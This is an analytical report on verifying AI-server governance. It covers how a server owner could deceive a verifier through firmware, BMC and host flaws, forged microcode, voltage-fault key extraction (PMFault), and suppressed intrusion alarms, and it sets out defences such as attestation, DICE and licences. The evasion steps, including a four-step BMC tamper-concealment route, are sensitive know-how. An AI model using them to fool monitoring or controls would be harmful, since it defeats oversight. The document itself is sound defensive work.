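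In a problem called PKfail, manufacturers shipped machines that trusted keys meant only for testing. *Critical UEFI Firmware Flaw Could Expose Millions of Servers* (Baran, 2026) notes that PKfail affected more than 200 device models, and that anyone with the matching private key could replace the trusted settings. Sarvepalli (2026), in a note for CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws, describes a weakness involving the UEFI Shell, a command line that runs before the operating system. Sarvepalli lists AMI and Cisco as affected and recommends watching for unauthorised changes to the machine's list of boot options. On a sealed server, the verifier would have to watch for these changes, because the owner might be the one making them.

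### The network-boot flaw of October 2026

Stage 6 can begin with the server downloading its bootloader over the network. Data centres often use this method, called PXE, to install operating systems on many servers at once. The UEFI firmware has to exchange network messages before it has checked what it is downloading.

On 22 October 2026 TianoCore, the project that maintains the open-source UEFI code EDK II, published an advisory on CVE-2026-97631, a flaw in its PXE driver that it rated 9.5 out of 10. The driver didn't properly limit the size of network error messages it copied into memory, so an oversized message could overwrite memory beyond the space reserved for it. An attacker had to be able to send the machine a message while it was booting from the network, but didn't need a password. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), an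 attack would reliably crash the machine, but running code on it also required knowing which firmware build it used.

In a laboratory, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with secure boot still on, by changing the signature checks in memory after the firmware had loaded. Baran adds that the attacker's code would run before measured boot had checked anything further. Such code could presumably give the TPM a false hash for the operating system. It couldn't erase the hashes already recorded, but those would cover only genuine firmware.

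The faulty calculation dated from April 2008. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that EDK II is in most servers because the main suppliers of UEFI firmware, including AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, build on it. Yet the package containing the PXE driver had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023. Researchers had already disclosed nine flaws in the same package in January 2024. Quarkslab's *PixieFail* explains that network boot originally used a few simple protocols, and that support for the newer internet protocol IPv6 added many more, each giving attackers more code to attack.

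Google's system, built on its Gemini models, flagged the flaw in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September by reading the code. The finders had planned to keep it private until January. But in September AMI publicly proposed a fix that described the problem, so anyone watching the project could have learned of it weeks before the advisory.

TianoCore merged a fix into the public code on 15 October, but a server needs new firmware from its own manufacturer. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) summarises the state of the fixes on 2 December:

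- HPE had new firmware for several server families, with builds dated 11 to 13 November.
- Supermicro was releasing fixes model by model, and offered those for many older boards only on request.
- AMD referred customers to whichever company made their server.
- Microsoft had fixed its own version of EDK II on 26 October.

Nobody had reported a real attack by then, though working attack code was reportedly public. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. ThreatRoundup cites the company's estimate of 6 to 12 months or more for critical UEFI fixes.

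Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, notes that the attack works only during a few moments of a network boot and requires some inside knowledge and tuning to the target's hardware. These obstacles hinder outsiders but hardly matter to an owner, who knows the firmware build, runs the network, can restart the machine through the BMC as often as necessary, and can set it to boot from the network. The attacker's code runs only once, according to Slashdot, but an owner could repeat the attack at every start or use it to install more persistent code.

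An owner with root gains from this flaw only if secure boot was restricting them. For example, if the verifier had locked the machine to one approved operating system, the owner could use the flaw to start a different one while secure boot still appeared to work. A machine that boots from its own disk isn't exposed this way, so a verifier could turn off network boot before sealing the server. However, many servers try network boot first when they power on, according to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026), and the verifier would have to ensure that neither the host nor the BMC could turn it back on.

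### Out of a virtual machine

A tenant who rents a virtual machine starts with much less access than the server's owner. The tenant may have root inside the virtual machine, but the hypervisor is supposed to prevent access to the host and to other tenants.

Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) describes Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. A tenant could use it to escape a virtual machine and gain root on the host, on both Intel and AMD processors.

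Januscape gives a tenant root on the host, and the tenant can then exploit any flaw in the lower layers that an owner with root could. It gives no new access to an owner who already has root. Cloud companies that rent out whole machines don't rely on a hypervisor to contain customers, but those customers have root from the start.

### Into system management mode

SMM code handles requests from the operating system. If it uses an address or length from a request without checking it, the operating system can make it overwrite SMM's protected memory. Someone with root access can use this to run code in SMM.

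In July 2025 CERT/CC published four flaws of this class that the security company Binarly had found in firmware for Gigabyte motherboards. They let an administrator run code in SMM and potentially install malware in the boot firmware. AMI, which supplied the underlying code, had already fixed them and told its customers privately, but some Gigabyte products still contained the faulty code. These were mostly desktop boards, so the episode is better evidence about how fixes get lost between companies than about AI servers.

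A flaw called Sinkclose, CVE-2023-31315, is more relevant because it affected AMD's server chips as well as its desktop ones. Enrique Nissim and Krzysztof Okupski of the security company IOActive presented it in August 2024. Firmware locks SMM's settings during start-up so that the operating system can't change them later. Sinkclose let someone with root access change them despite the lock and then run code in SMM. The fault was in the processor design rather than in one manufacturer's firmware. AMD issued fixes for its server chips through new boot firmware.

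Vulners' *AMD EPYC™ and AMD EPYC™ Embedded Series Processor Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that AMD's February 2026 bulletin on its EPYC server processors includes further System Management Mode (SMM) flaws.

An attacker in system management mode (SMM) can watch or alter the operating system from a more privileged level, but a server's owner can do that without SMM. The owner is more likely to want SMM for its control over the boot firmware's flash chip, or to interfere with a hypervisor or monitoring program that the verifier had installed and locked.

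### Forged microcode

A processor should accept a microcode patch only if its manufacturer signed it. In February 2025 Google's security researchers disclosed CVE-2024-56161, a flaw that let them load their own patches onto AMD processors. It affected the first four generations of AMD's Zen design, and AMD later added the fifth to its list of affected processors.

The flaw was in how the processor computed the fingerprint that the signature covered. A secure hash function makes it impractical to create two patches with the same fingerprint. AMD instead used CMAC, which does so only if its key is secret. Every processor had to contain the key, and the researchers found that AMD had used an example key printed in a NIST document. Anyone who knew the key could construct a different patch that passed the check.

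Exploiting the flaw required root access on the host, outside any virtual machine. To demonstrate it, the researchers made the processor's random number generator return 4 every time. Programs use random numbers to create encryption keys, so a malicious version of this change could make those keys predictable without altering any program. The researchers also warned that the flaw could defeat AMD's confidential computing.

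Google reported the flaw to AMD in September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix in December. The fix replaces the fingerprint function and changes the security controller's firmware so that the corrected check is in place before the main cores can load any patch. A forged patch disappears when the machine restarts, but the owner of an unfixed machine could load it again. Without rollback protection, an owner could also restore the flaw on a fixed machine.

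Cryptographic mistakes of this kind are rare, and a verifier couldn't have found this one by reading the boot firmware, because the check was inside the processor.

### The security controller and AMD's 2026 bulletins

In February 2026 AMD disclosed flaws that it and outside auditors had found in EPYC processors. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) lists 19 of them, three rated high severity, 14 medium and two low. They affect boards for every main EPYC generation from the 7001 series to the 9005 series. Some concern the IOMMU, the component that can stop a compromised BMC from reading the host's memory.

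One of the three high-severity flaws, CVE-2025-52533, concerns an on-chip debug interface, which engineers use to inspect a processor's internal state. According to AMD (2026), a privileged attacker could turn the interface on and then possibly read or alter protected data. In its severity score, AMD classes the attack as possible over a network for someone with high privileges. The attacker wouldn't need to open the case, so a tamper boundary wouldn't prevent the attack.

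Three months later, AMD (2026) published CVE-2025-61972, which affects the security controller itself. Certain registers, which hold the chip's settings, lacked a lock. An administrator of the host could use them to access the network that connects the parts of the chip, and then potentially run code on the controller. The controller helps check the boot firmware and protects the keys for confidential computing, so an owner who controlled it could undermine guarantees designed to hold even against root.

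Intel's chips, which the DGX B200 uses as host processors, have similar problems. SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) counts more than 80 flaws in the two companies' February advisories. Intel's advisories included flaws in its management engine that could leak information or stop the engine working, and one in its confidential computing features that could lead to full compromise.

AMD supplies its fixes to server makers, which have to build and test new boot firmware for each board. Supermicro's bulletin has 39 entries for boards or groups of boards, with different version numbers for the fix, and Supermicro was still testing some of these versions when it published the list. A verifier therefore can't treat one version number as the safe one for all EPYC servers.

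### Severity scores and the owner

The flaws require very different starting positions.

| Flaw | Layer | Where the attacker starts | Possible result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) | Hypervisor | Inside a virtual machine | Root on the host | Update to the Linux kernel |
| CVE-2026-97631 | UEFI firmware | Network, during network boot | Running code before the operating system starts; bypassing secure boot | New boot firmware, or network boot turned off |
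| CVE-2023-31315 (Sinkclose) | SMM | Host root | Running code in SMM | New boot firmware |
| CVE-2024-56161 | Microcode | Host root | Changing how the processor executes instructions | New microcode and controller firmware |
| CVE-2025-52533 | On-chip debug interface | High privileges | Reading or altering protected data | New boot firmware |
| CVE-2025-61972 | Security controller | Host root | Running code on the controller | New boot firmware |

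None of these attacks starts from physical access, so the tamper boundary would not directly block any of them. It would help against physical attacks, such as using an external programmer to rewrite parts of a fused machine's flash chip, which 3mdeb notes is still possible.

As with Supermicro's update flaws, many host flaws get lower severity scores because exploiting them requires high privileges. The microcode flaw scored 7.2, but would have scored 7.8 if it had required no privileges, and 9.0 if the attack had also counted as easy. The higher scores better reflect the risk from an owner, who has root access and time to practise. A verifier that patched only flaws rated 9 or above would have fixed the network-boot flaw quickly and left the microcode flaw for later, even though the owner could exploit it at any time with a normal login.

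### The host compared with the BMC

The host runs much more software than the BMC. By Matrosov and Pagani's count, a BMC has more code than a standard Linux kernel, but a host also runs boot firmware, GPU drivers, often a hypervisor, and whatever its users install. An outsider or tenant can look for a flaw anywhere in this software. An owner already controls most of it, so only a smaller part has to resist the owner's attacks, mainly boot firmware, SMM, microcode and the security controller. This part probably contains less code than the BMC, but the controller's firmware and the microcode are much harder for outsiders to inspect than OpenBMC.

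Patching speed varies more within the host than between the host and the BMC. An owner can update a Linux kernel without waiting for the server maker, so a fix for a flaw like Januscape can arrive quickly. A boot firmware fix has to pass through several companies. HPE released its builds about four weeks after TianoCore merged the fix for the network-boot flaw, which is quick for this field. ThreatRoundup found that many older Supermicro boards still had no generally available fix three weeks after HPE's release. BMC fixes are delayed in the same way, as the slow repairs to Pantsdown showed.

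Host processors differ from BMCs most in their exposure to untrusted programs. A host runs its users' programs, which a BMC isn't meant to do, and a cloud company may not know who wrote those programs or what they do. The host is therefore the natural way in for a tenant, while an intruder who has reached the management network may find the BMC easier to attack.

An owner can enter through both the BMC and the host and use one to attack the other, so patching only one would still leave it open to attack through the other. The BMC makes it much easier to attack network boot, while root on the host gives the owner a path to SMM, microcode and the security controller, which the BMC normally can't reach as directly.

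## Which governance functions depend on the controller or the host

Control of the BMC or the host helps an owner deceive a verifier only if the verifier relies on that component. A server covered by an AI agreement might have to record tampering, meter its use, show where it is, accept a usage licence, update its accelerators' firmware and pass on attestation reports. Depending on the design, the BMC or host may produce the evidence for these functions, only carry evidence that another component has signed, or play no part.

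### Forging, delaying and withholding

If an accelerator signs a message with a private key that never leaves the chip, a compromised BMC that relays the message to the verifier can't change it without invalidating the signature. It can only delay or drop the message. But if the BMC itself takes a reading and signs it, whoever controls the BMC can sign anything, including a false reading. The verifier would then receive a valid signature and have no reason to investigate.

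A withheld message is easier to notice, as long as the verifier was expecting one. Its absence may have an innocent cause, such as a broken cable.

An owner could deceive the verifier by delaying messages. They could spend an afternoon collecting a year's worth of signed reports that the enclosure is intact, then open it and send one report a day. To prevent this, the verifier can send an unpredictable number, called a challenge, which the device must include in its signed reply. The owner can't collect replies to challenges that the verifier hasn't sent yet.

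A signature doesn't correct false input. O'Gara and colleagues note that even a highly trustworthy cryptographic module gives untrustworthy output if someone has corrupted its input data. The same applies to a guarantee processor that takes its power readings from the BMC.

### The dependency table

The table separates products already in use from proposals. It assumes that the accelerator's own checks work and that nobody has copied its keys.

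| Function and design | Status | Role of the BMC or host | What the verifier still knows if that component is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording tampering with a case-opening switch | Shipped | BMC reads the switch and keeps the record | Nothing from the record, though an inspector may find damage |
| Recording tampering with an independent sensor circuit | Proposed for AI servers | None in detection; may carry signed status messages | The enclosure was intact when the circuit last answered a challenge |
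| Metering with monitoring software | Shipped | Host collects and sends the readings | Only what outside evidence shows, such as the site's electricity use |
| Metering inside the accelerator | Proposed | Carries a signed total | Use up to the last authentic total |
| Location from a program on the host | Demonstrated privately | Host runs the program and carries its messages | Little, if the host measures the delay |
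| Location from a reply signed by the accelerator | Proposed | Carries the challenge and reply | The accelerator's maximum distance from each timing server |
| Usage licence checked by the accelerator | Proposed | Carries the licence | The accelerator can't exceed its last valid licence |
| Updating accelerator firmware | Shipped | BMC carries the firmware and reports the result | The accelerator accepts only signed firmware, but the version is uncertain |
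| Relaying attestation | Shipped | Host carries the GPU's signed report | What the GPU had loaded at the last authentic report |

### Metering and licences

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is a shipped product that resembles a metering system. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), it became generally available in May 2026, at no cost, for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. A program on the host sends GPU readings to a cloud service. NVIDIA describes the service as opt-in and says customers install it themselves.

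This suits an operator looking for faulty or idle GPUs, but an owner trying to hide computation could stop the program or replace it with one that sends invented readings. The service also uses NVIDIA's remote attestation to check the GPUs' integrity, which gives better evidence about the GPUs but doesn't show that the host passed on their usage figures unaltered.

Accelerators already count operations and memory transfers, mainly to help programmers find faults and improve performance. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset these counters. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest approach to metering, but the weakest against an adversary. A secure meter would prevent resets and let the accelerator sign its total. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy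 widely.

A BMC that only carried the signed total might still interfere with the meter, because it controls the server's power. Suppose the accelerator saved its running total to permanent memory once an hour. A compromised BMC could cut the power after 59 minutes, restart the machine and repeat, and the meter would never record any use. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a capacitor that powers a final save during a power cut, or rounding the total up at each start. Adding an hour at every start would prevent this attack, but honest users would lose up to an hour of their allowance per restart.

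Petrie and Aarne also consider replacing the BMC module with a version that acts as the guarantee processor. The module is easy to replace in some servers, and it already has access to information such as power use. However, it isn't on the main data path, so an attacker may find it easier to feed it false readings. The replacement module would also have to be trusted, so ordinary BMC software would be a poor basis for it.

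A usage licence can depend much less on the BMC. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, each licence permits a fixed amount of computation, and the accelerator makes three checks before accepting it:

- The licence has a valid signature, which the accelerator checks with a public key that nobody can change.
- It names that particular accelerator.
- Its serial number is higher than that of the last licence used.

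A compromised BMC can't write its own licence, move one to another accelerator or use one twice. When the licence's allowance runs out, the accelerator slows down or stops. Ansari describes a version in which the accelerator falls to 1% of its normal performance.

Intel already sells a related product, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences for certain processor features. It shows that such licensing can work commercially, but it is weaker evidence about treaty enforcement, where the customer might be a state with far more to gain from bypassing the licensing restrictions.

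### Location

Location verification relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A server in a known place sends a challenge, the accelerator signs a reply, and the server measures the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the accelerator's distance from the server can't exceed

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the accelerator within 1,500 kilometres. Several servers in different places can narrow the area.

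If a compromised host delays the reply, the accelerator appears farther away than it is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could respond by treating any chip that could be in a forbidden country, given its measured delay, as if it were there. They worry more about replies that arrive faster than expected. Internet traffic takes detours and travels slower than light, so a practical system might use typical delays to produce tighter estimates. An owner with a private fibre connection could then make the chip seem closer than it was. An owner who copied the signing key could go further and answer from a different chip in a permitted country.

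NVIDIA has privately demonstrated location software to customers, according to TechInformed, citing Reuters. Customers could choose to install the software, which would estimate location from the time taken to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. A compromised host can report any delay if the software measures it, but can only lengthen the delay if NVIDIA's servers time a reply signed by the GPU.

A location law need not require either method. As drafted, the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would accept facility inspections, company statements or location signals from chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill. An inspector who finds the chip and checks its identity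 doesn't have to trust the BMC or host, although the visit costs money.

### The switch under the lid

Many ordinary servers have a switch that changes position when someone opens the case, and software on the BMC commonly reads it. Xu's *Add chassis intrusion sensor daemon* added this feature to OpenBMC with a program that reads the signal from an input pin or the motherboard's chipset and shares the status with the BMC's other software. A related change made the status available through Redfish.

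The record of case openings depends on the BMC's software. In OpenBMC's current code, *ChassisIntrusionSensor.cpp* sets the status to "Normal" or "HardwareIntrusion" and writes the corresponding log entry. In one mode, the warning remains after someone closes the case, until an outside request resets it. The reset also creates a log entry, but an administrator can clear the log. For one type of sensor, the program clears the hardware's warning after every reading, so the BMC's software may then hold the only record that anyone opened the case.

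Intrusion detection can also fail by accident. The version that reads an input pin starts with the status "Normal" and apparently waits for the signal to change before reading it, so it could miss a case that someone opened while the BMC had no power. A 2022 reply in the OpenBMC mailing list thread *Intrusion sensor problem on Lewisburg C621* reported that the chipset version had never fully worked and that the respondent's organisation didn't support it on any of its platforms.

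The *Intrusion Detection Guide*, an independent tutorial for OpenBMC, describes a better circuit, with a switch wired so that a broken wire registers as an open case. A small battery powers a latch circuit that records an opening even while the server is unplugged. A coin battery would last about five years at the guide's target current of under five microamps.

These are sensible precautions against a broken wire or a thief who unplugs the server. But the BMC reads the latch and then clears it when the server starts. The guide's check for a removed battery also relies on a key and a reference value in the BMC's storage. An attacker who controls the BMC could therefore erase the warning from the latch and falsify the battery check.

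The owner of a sealed server could exploit this dependence by attacking the software first:

1. The owner takes control of the BMC through a management connection, which leaves the enclosure untouched.
2. The owner changes the BMC's software so that it always reports a closed case.
3. The owner opens the enclosure. The switch works, but the altered software ignores it.
4. The verifier asks for the status and receives "Normal".

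A visibly broken seal might still expose the owner at the next inspection, but an automatic response could fail completely if it relied on the BMC to pass on the alarm. For example, if the BMC was supposed to signal another chip to erase its keys but did not send the signal, the keys would survive the intrusion.

### A separate sensor circuit

An independent circuit connects the sensors directly to whatever erases the keys or disables the accelerator. Its alarm doesn't pass through the BMC, so changing the BMC's software can't suppress it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using several sensors, each able to trigger the response on its own, so an attacker can't prevent it by disabling just one.

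The enclosure can also supply a key. A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences, such as those in the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure's walls. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the device can no longer recreate the key, even if the device had no power when the mesh was cut. The accelerator could then be unable to sign messages or decrypt data it needs. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key may take seconds, whereas some attacks require a response within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design that uses the same circuitry to monitor the enclosure after start-up and delete the key if it detects tampering.

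Petrie and Aarne also propose that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal. If each signal is signed with a key that tampering destroys, and answers a new challenge, the BMC can carry it safely, because the BMC could block a signal but couldn't create a valid one once the key is destroyed.

The BMC might still affect the circuit by changing the server's physical conditions. Petrie and Aarne suggest, among other sensors, one that detects rapid temperature changes, and the BMC often controls the fans. A compromised BMC could perhaps overheat the enclosure and cause a false alarm, which would be very expensive if the response destroyed the accelerators. To stop anyone from triggering a destructive response remotely, a design therefore has to cover cooling and power as well as network commands.

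### What happens when messages stop

A function fails safe for the verifier if losing its messages can't give the owner more freedom. A usage licence that the accelerator checks fails safe because the accelerator eventually stops if the licence is missing. Location checks, attestation and the "all OK" signal can also fail safe if the verifier refuses to issue a new licence until the missing message arrives.

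An alarm that sends a message only after tampering does not fail safe, because a blocked alarm looks the same as one that has detected nothing. Withheld firmware updates leave old flaws in place. If a meter has no enforced limit, the accelerator keeps working even when the meter stops reporting. A compromised BMC can also discard an order to shut down. A verifier is better protected if the machine needs regular permission to keep running than if it runs until told to stop.

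Treating missing reports as suspicious would also flag honest owners. Suppose an owner has 10,000 sealed servers and 99.9% of them report successfully each day. About ten would miss a report every day even if nobody was cheating. The verifier could allow a week for repairs before acting, but that would also give a dishonest owner a week. If servers stop working without a licence, an intruder who compromised the BMCs could shut down an honest owner's data centre by blocking its licences.

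### PMFault

A component that only carries signed messages normally cannot forge them, but it can if it extracts the signing key from the component that holds it. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) extracted a key from a protected part of a host processor by using the server's management connections to change the processor's voltage.

A processor can make mistakes if its voltage falls too low. Earlier researchers caused such mistakes through an Intel software control, which Intel then disabled in response. Others opened the machine and attached wires to the connection between the processor and its voltage regulator, the chip that supplies its power. Chen and Oswald found that regulators on some servers have a second control connection, called PMBus, which the BMC can reach. Software could therefore cause these mistakes without anyone opening the machine.

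The researchers' main test used a Supermicro X11SSL-CF board with an Intel Xeon E3-1220 v6 processor and an AST2400 BMC. The attacker needed root access to the host but no BMC password, because the in-band channel required no login. Someone with a BMC login could also attack over the management network. They could install altered BMC firmware or use an ordinary management function that passes messages to devices on the board.

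The target was an enclave, a protected region that Intel's SGX technology creates for code and data that even root shouldn't be able to read or alter. Inside it, a program was creating RSA signatures. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, whose product *N* is public. To save time, the program computes each signature in two halves, one for each prime. If low voltage corrupts only the half for *q*, the faulty signature *s* reveals *p*:

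p = gcd(sᵉ − m, N)

Here *m* is the value being signed, *e* is a public number, and gcd is the greatest common divisor. The attacker can then divide *N* by *p* to get *q*, and use both primes to work out the private key.

Chen and Oswald ran 253 tests in 545 minutes. Faults occurred in 194 tests, and 66 of these let them recover the key. They succeeded in 26% of all tests, or about once every eight minutes.

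They also raised the voltage to 2.84 volts, above the processor's specified maximum of 1.52. This permanently destroyed the processor within a few seconds, and they repeated the result on a second one. Results on other boards varied.

| Board | Result |
|---|---|
| Supermicro X11SSL-CF | Recovered a key from an enclave and destroyed two processors |
| Supermicro X11SPG-TF and X11SSE-F | Lowered the voltage until the machines crashed; did not attempt damage, because the boards were borrowed |
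| ASRock E3C246D4I-2T | Cut the processor's power from the host, so that someone had to disconnect the machine's power to recover it |
| Supermicro X12DPi-NT6 | Found no working attack |

The X12 board already had several defences when the researchers reported the problem. Its BMC checked firmware signatures and filtered messages to the regulator, and the host processor had no direct connection to the regulator. Supermicro acknowledged the problem on the older X11 boards and said it was looking into fixes. Intel examined its own server boards and did not find them vulnerable.

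The X12's defences are an improvement, but its filter and update check both run on the BMC. An attacker who gained control of the BMC another way might be able to bypass the filter, which is a reasonable concern given Supermicro's later trouble with update checks. Chen and Oswald therefore recommend building a voltage limit into the regulator, which would prevent the permanent damage whatever software was in control. To protect enclaves, they recommend hardware inside the processor package, such as a circuit that continuously monitors the voltage.

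SGX attestation would not have revealed the attack to a verifier, because it doesn't cover the BMC's firmware or the wiring between the BMC and the voltage regulator. The processor could have attested correctly that it had loaded the right enclave while the BMC was causing errors inside it. A tamper boundary would not have helped either, unless its sensors also monitored the processor's supply voltage.

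If a design keeps a governance key in the host's protected environment, an owner who extracted that key could forge usage records or location replies, even if the host was only supposed to relay them.

Chen and Oswald did not test accelerators. They warn that a compromised expansion card, such as a graphics card, might send the same commands to the host's regulator, but the target would still be the host. To attack an accelerator in the same way, a management controller would have to move the accelerator's voltage outside the safe range, and the resulting error would have to expose a key or defeat a check. GPUs have different power circuits and protections, so a test on the actual board is needed to show whether the attack works on them.

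## Checking firmware from outside by attestation

Because compromised firmware can misreport its own version, attestation measures the firmware before it runs. A smaller program, which the owner should be unable to change, hashes the firmware, and the verifier receives a signed record of that hash. This works well against changes to code stored in flash memory but poorly against attacks on a BMC that is already running, which many known BMC flaws allow.

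### From power-on to a signed answer

The details differ between devices, but attestation generally takes seven steps:

1. The device starts running code that its manufacturer built permanently into the chip.
2. Before running the next piece of firmware, this code hashes it and notes settings such as whether debugging is on. The result is the measurement.
3. The code derives or unlocks a signing key, using a secret that belongs to that one device.
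4. Each later stage measures the stage after it.
5. The verifier sends a challenge, a fresh random number.
6. The device signs that number together with its measurements.
7. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares each measurement with a reference value, which is the hash of firmware it has decided to accept.

Like the host's measured boot, attestation doesn't stop bad firmware from running, so a server still needs secure boot. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that attestation requires a private key on the device, whereas secure boot needs only a public one. An attacker who extracts the private key can forge reports.

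A device that loads several pieces of firmware has to combine their measurements. DMTF's *SPDM Architecture White Paper* describes a common method, which starts from a string of zeros and adds one entry at a time:

M₀ = 0

Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here *eᵢ* is the next log entry, such as the hash of a boot stage or a record of the hardware's settings. The symbol ‖ joins two strings end to end, and H is the hash function. After three entries, the value is H(H(H(0 ‖ e₁) ‖ e₂) ‖ e₃).

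Suppose the third entry describes malicious firmware. Once that firmware is running, it can add more entries, but it can't remove its own entry, because it would have to find other inputs that hash to the value the verifier expects. The device therefore only has to protect M. The log can be stored anywhere, even on the owner's disk, because the verifier recomputes M from the log and would detect any changed entry.

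### DICE ties the key to the firmware

If a device had one fixed signing key and its main firmware could use it, malicious firmware could sign a false set of measurements. DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, avoids this by giving each version of the firmware a different key. It is a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. In simplified form, each layer's secret depends on the secret of the layer below and on the new layer's code:

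sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁; hash of layer i)

The lower layer computes *sᵢ* and derives a key pair from it. It then signs a certificate that contains the new public key and the measurement of the new layer. Finally, it passes *sᵢ*, but not *sᵢ₋₁*, to the new layer and starts it.

Changing one byte of the BMC's firmware therefore changes its key. The altered firmware can sign whatever it is given, but only with a key whose certificate carries the wrong hash. A patch changes the key too, so someone who stole the old version's key can't use it to impersonate the patched version.

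This protection fails if an attacker takes over a low layer before it has discarded its secret. The attacker can then compute the secrets of all the layers above and issue certificates for firmware that never ran. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, therefore makes trust in any layer depend on trust in all the layers below it.

The draft also defines warning flags that a certificate can carry. One means that the firmware can be debugged. Another, "notRuntimeMeasured", means that the firmware is not measured again after it loads into memory.

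### SPDM questions the parts inside

A server has many devices with firmware, and each needs a way to receive the verifier's request. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) provides a common set of messages for this. SPDM comes from DMTF, the industry body behind Redfish, and is now an international standard, published by ISO as *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

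The two devices first agree on an SPDM version and on cryptographic methods. The requesting device then fetches the other's certificates, sends it a random number to sign and requests its measurements. They can also set up an encrypted session. These messages can travel over MCTP, the internal protocol over which Moore found BMCs that accepted any device attached to the bus. A BMC that required SPDM could reject a counterfeit card, though it would still need to handle the card's messages safely.

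A product can support SPDM without being able to attest, because the SPDM specification, DMTF's *DSP0274 1.4.0*, makes the requests for a signed challenge and for measurements both optional. A simple component may return measurements it cannot sign, so a verifier would have no proof of where they came from. A device may also return stored values instead of measuring again when asked.

HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)* explains that HPE's BMCs have used SPDM to check option cards since iLO 6 version 1.10. Administrators can see the details through Redfish. These checks are useful to an owner worried about counterfeit cards, but a verifier who distrusts the owner should use the BMC only as a relay to send its own challenge to the card, and should check the card's signature itself.

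A genuine signature could still come from the wrong machine, because an owner might forward the verifier's request to an identical, unaltered BMC in another room and return its response. To prevent this, the verifier could record the identity key of every relevant part just before sealing the server, and afterwards accept only signatures that match those keys. The owner would then have to open the enclosure and move the unaltered part elsewhere to relay its responses.

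### Roots of trust made for servers

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into a larger chip, such as a host processor or a GPU. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the group that maintains it, gives its size as about a quarter of a square millimetre. Caliptra can start and produce its chain of DICE certificates in less than 200 milliseconds.

The chip's fuses hold Caliptra's secret in scrambled form. On a cold start, Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the secret, uses it to derive the first identity key and immediately clears the unscrambled copy. For its most valuable secrets, Caliptra's threat model assumes that the attacker already controls all the changeable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own. This assumption suits a server whose owner may be the attacker. The model excludes attacks that cut into the chip.

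Caliptra has two modes. In passive mode, it measures its own firmware, but the rest of the chip has to supply the other measurements. If the chip's start-up code supplies a false hash, Caliptra will sign it. In subsystem mode, added in version 2.0 in July 2025, Caliptra also checks the chip's other firmware and authorises it to run.

OpenTitan is another open-source root of trust. Google started the project, and the non-profit company lowRISC coordinates it. OpenTitan can be a separate chip or a block inside a larger one. As a separate chip, it could guard a BMC whose own processor has no strong root of trust.

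Many servers already use separate guard chips, though their designs are usually closed. The DGX B200 has roots of trust for its BMC, its host boot firmware and its GPU-tray controller. A guard chip typically checks a controller's flash memory before letting the controller start. The check works even if the controller's own secure boot is weak or absent.

The weak point is the wiring between the guard chip, the flash and the controller. CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker with reasonable skill and physical access can attach a device to those wires and defeat the check, for example by sending one firmware image to the guard chip and another to the controller. A sound tamper boundary prevents this, so a separate guard chip is considerably more trustworthy inside a sealed server than in an open one.

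### What ships in 2026

Parts of the system are already commercially available. NVIDIA offers remote attestation for its data-centre GPUs and publishes reference values for its network products. HPE's newer BMCs can query option cards, and hosts with a TPM can record their own start-up.

Caliptra's use in current hardware is less certain. In a statement, CHIPS Alliance says that Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server processors. This is good evidence that the companies plan to use Caliptra, but not that chips containing it are already in data centres. NVIDIA contributed to the specification, but the statement does not list it among the companies committed to using the design.

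Accelerators also have gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states. It calls for every accelerator to have a built-in root of trust, its own identity and the ability to attest. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected environment on the host processor to isolate memory and verify code.

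Attestation is probably least advanced in smaller parts. The Trusted Computing Group does not expect every component to support attestation, or the attestation of those that do to cover everything that interacts with them. Caliptra first prioritized chips that handle users' unencrypted data, and only version 2.0 extended its scope to BMCs, memory modules, power supplies and programmable logic. Designs based on version 2.0 will take time to reach servers. Until then, a verifier should assume that it can't get an attestation from a power supply or a signal-boosting chip unless the manufacturer demonstrates otherwise.

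The BMC falls in between. A guard chip may check the BMC's firmware at every start, but the verifier also needs the chip to sign the result and answer a fresh challenge. A parts list that includes a root of trust doesn't show whether the chip does this.

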